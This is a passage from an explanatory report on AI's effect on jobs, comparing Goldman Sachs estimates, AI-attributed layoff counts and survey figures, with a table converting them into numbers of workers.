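By the end of May, Goldman had lowered its estimate to about 11,000 a month, mostly because of data center construction (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy*). AI's effect on office work hadn't eased. A new job for an electrician offsets a billing clerk's lost job in the total, but it doesn't help the clerk much. Many of the construction jobs will also end when the buildings are finished.

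Goldman also tracks layoffs that companies publicly blame on AI. The total was 136,000 after a record 21,900 in April. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that it had reached 208,000 by October, though October itself had only about 1,200. The monthly figures vary so much that a writer could pick one to suit almost any story. The total also depends on what companies announce. Some will blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others will not mention AI's role in theirs.

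In November, Goldman still thought the wave of AI layoffs had been delayed rather than avoided. It expected little hiring and little firing to continue for another year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

### How many people each figure describes

Converting the main results into numbers of people or jobs makes it easier to see how far apart they are. The first two rows apply the survey percentages to the 156.8 million people at work in October.

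| What it measures | Approximate number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults reporting task replacement (estimated 11%) | 17 million | Up to March 2026 |
| Workers who said they had lost a job to AI (3%) | 4.7 million | 2023 to August 2026 |
| White-collar jobs missing from the earlier trend | 1.5 million | Up to late 2026 |
| Layoffs that companies blamed on AI | 208,000 | May 2023 to October 2026 |
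| Net jobs lost, at Goldman's April rate of 16,000 a month | 192,000 | One year |

The second and fourth rows cover nearly the same period but differ by a factor of more than 20. Companies don't announce every small layoff, and their figures don't include freelancers who lose a client. Workers may blame AI when the real reason was something else. The true number is probably somewhere in the wide range between the two.

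The figures in the first and last rows are compatible in size. If each of the 17 million people had handed over two hours of a 40-hour week, those hours would add up to about 860,000 full-time jobs. That is over four times Goldman's estimate for a year, so most of the time would have gone into other work instead of job cuts. If each had handed over only half an hour, the total would be about 215,000 jobs, close to Goldman's figure. This check only compares sizes, because the periods and the people don't match exactly.
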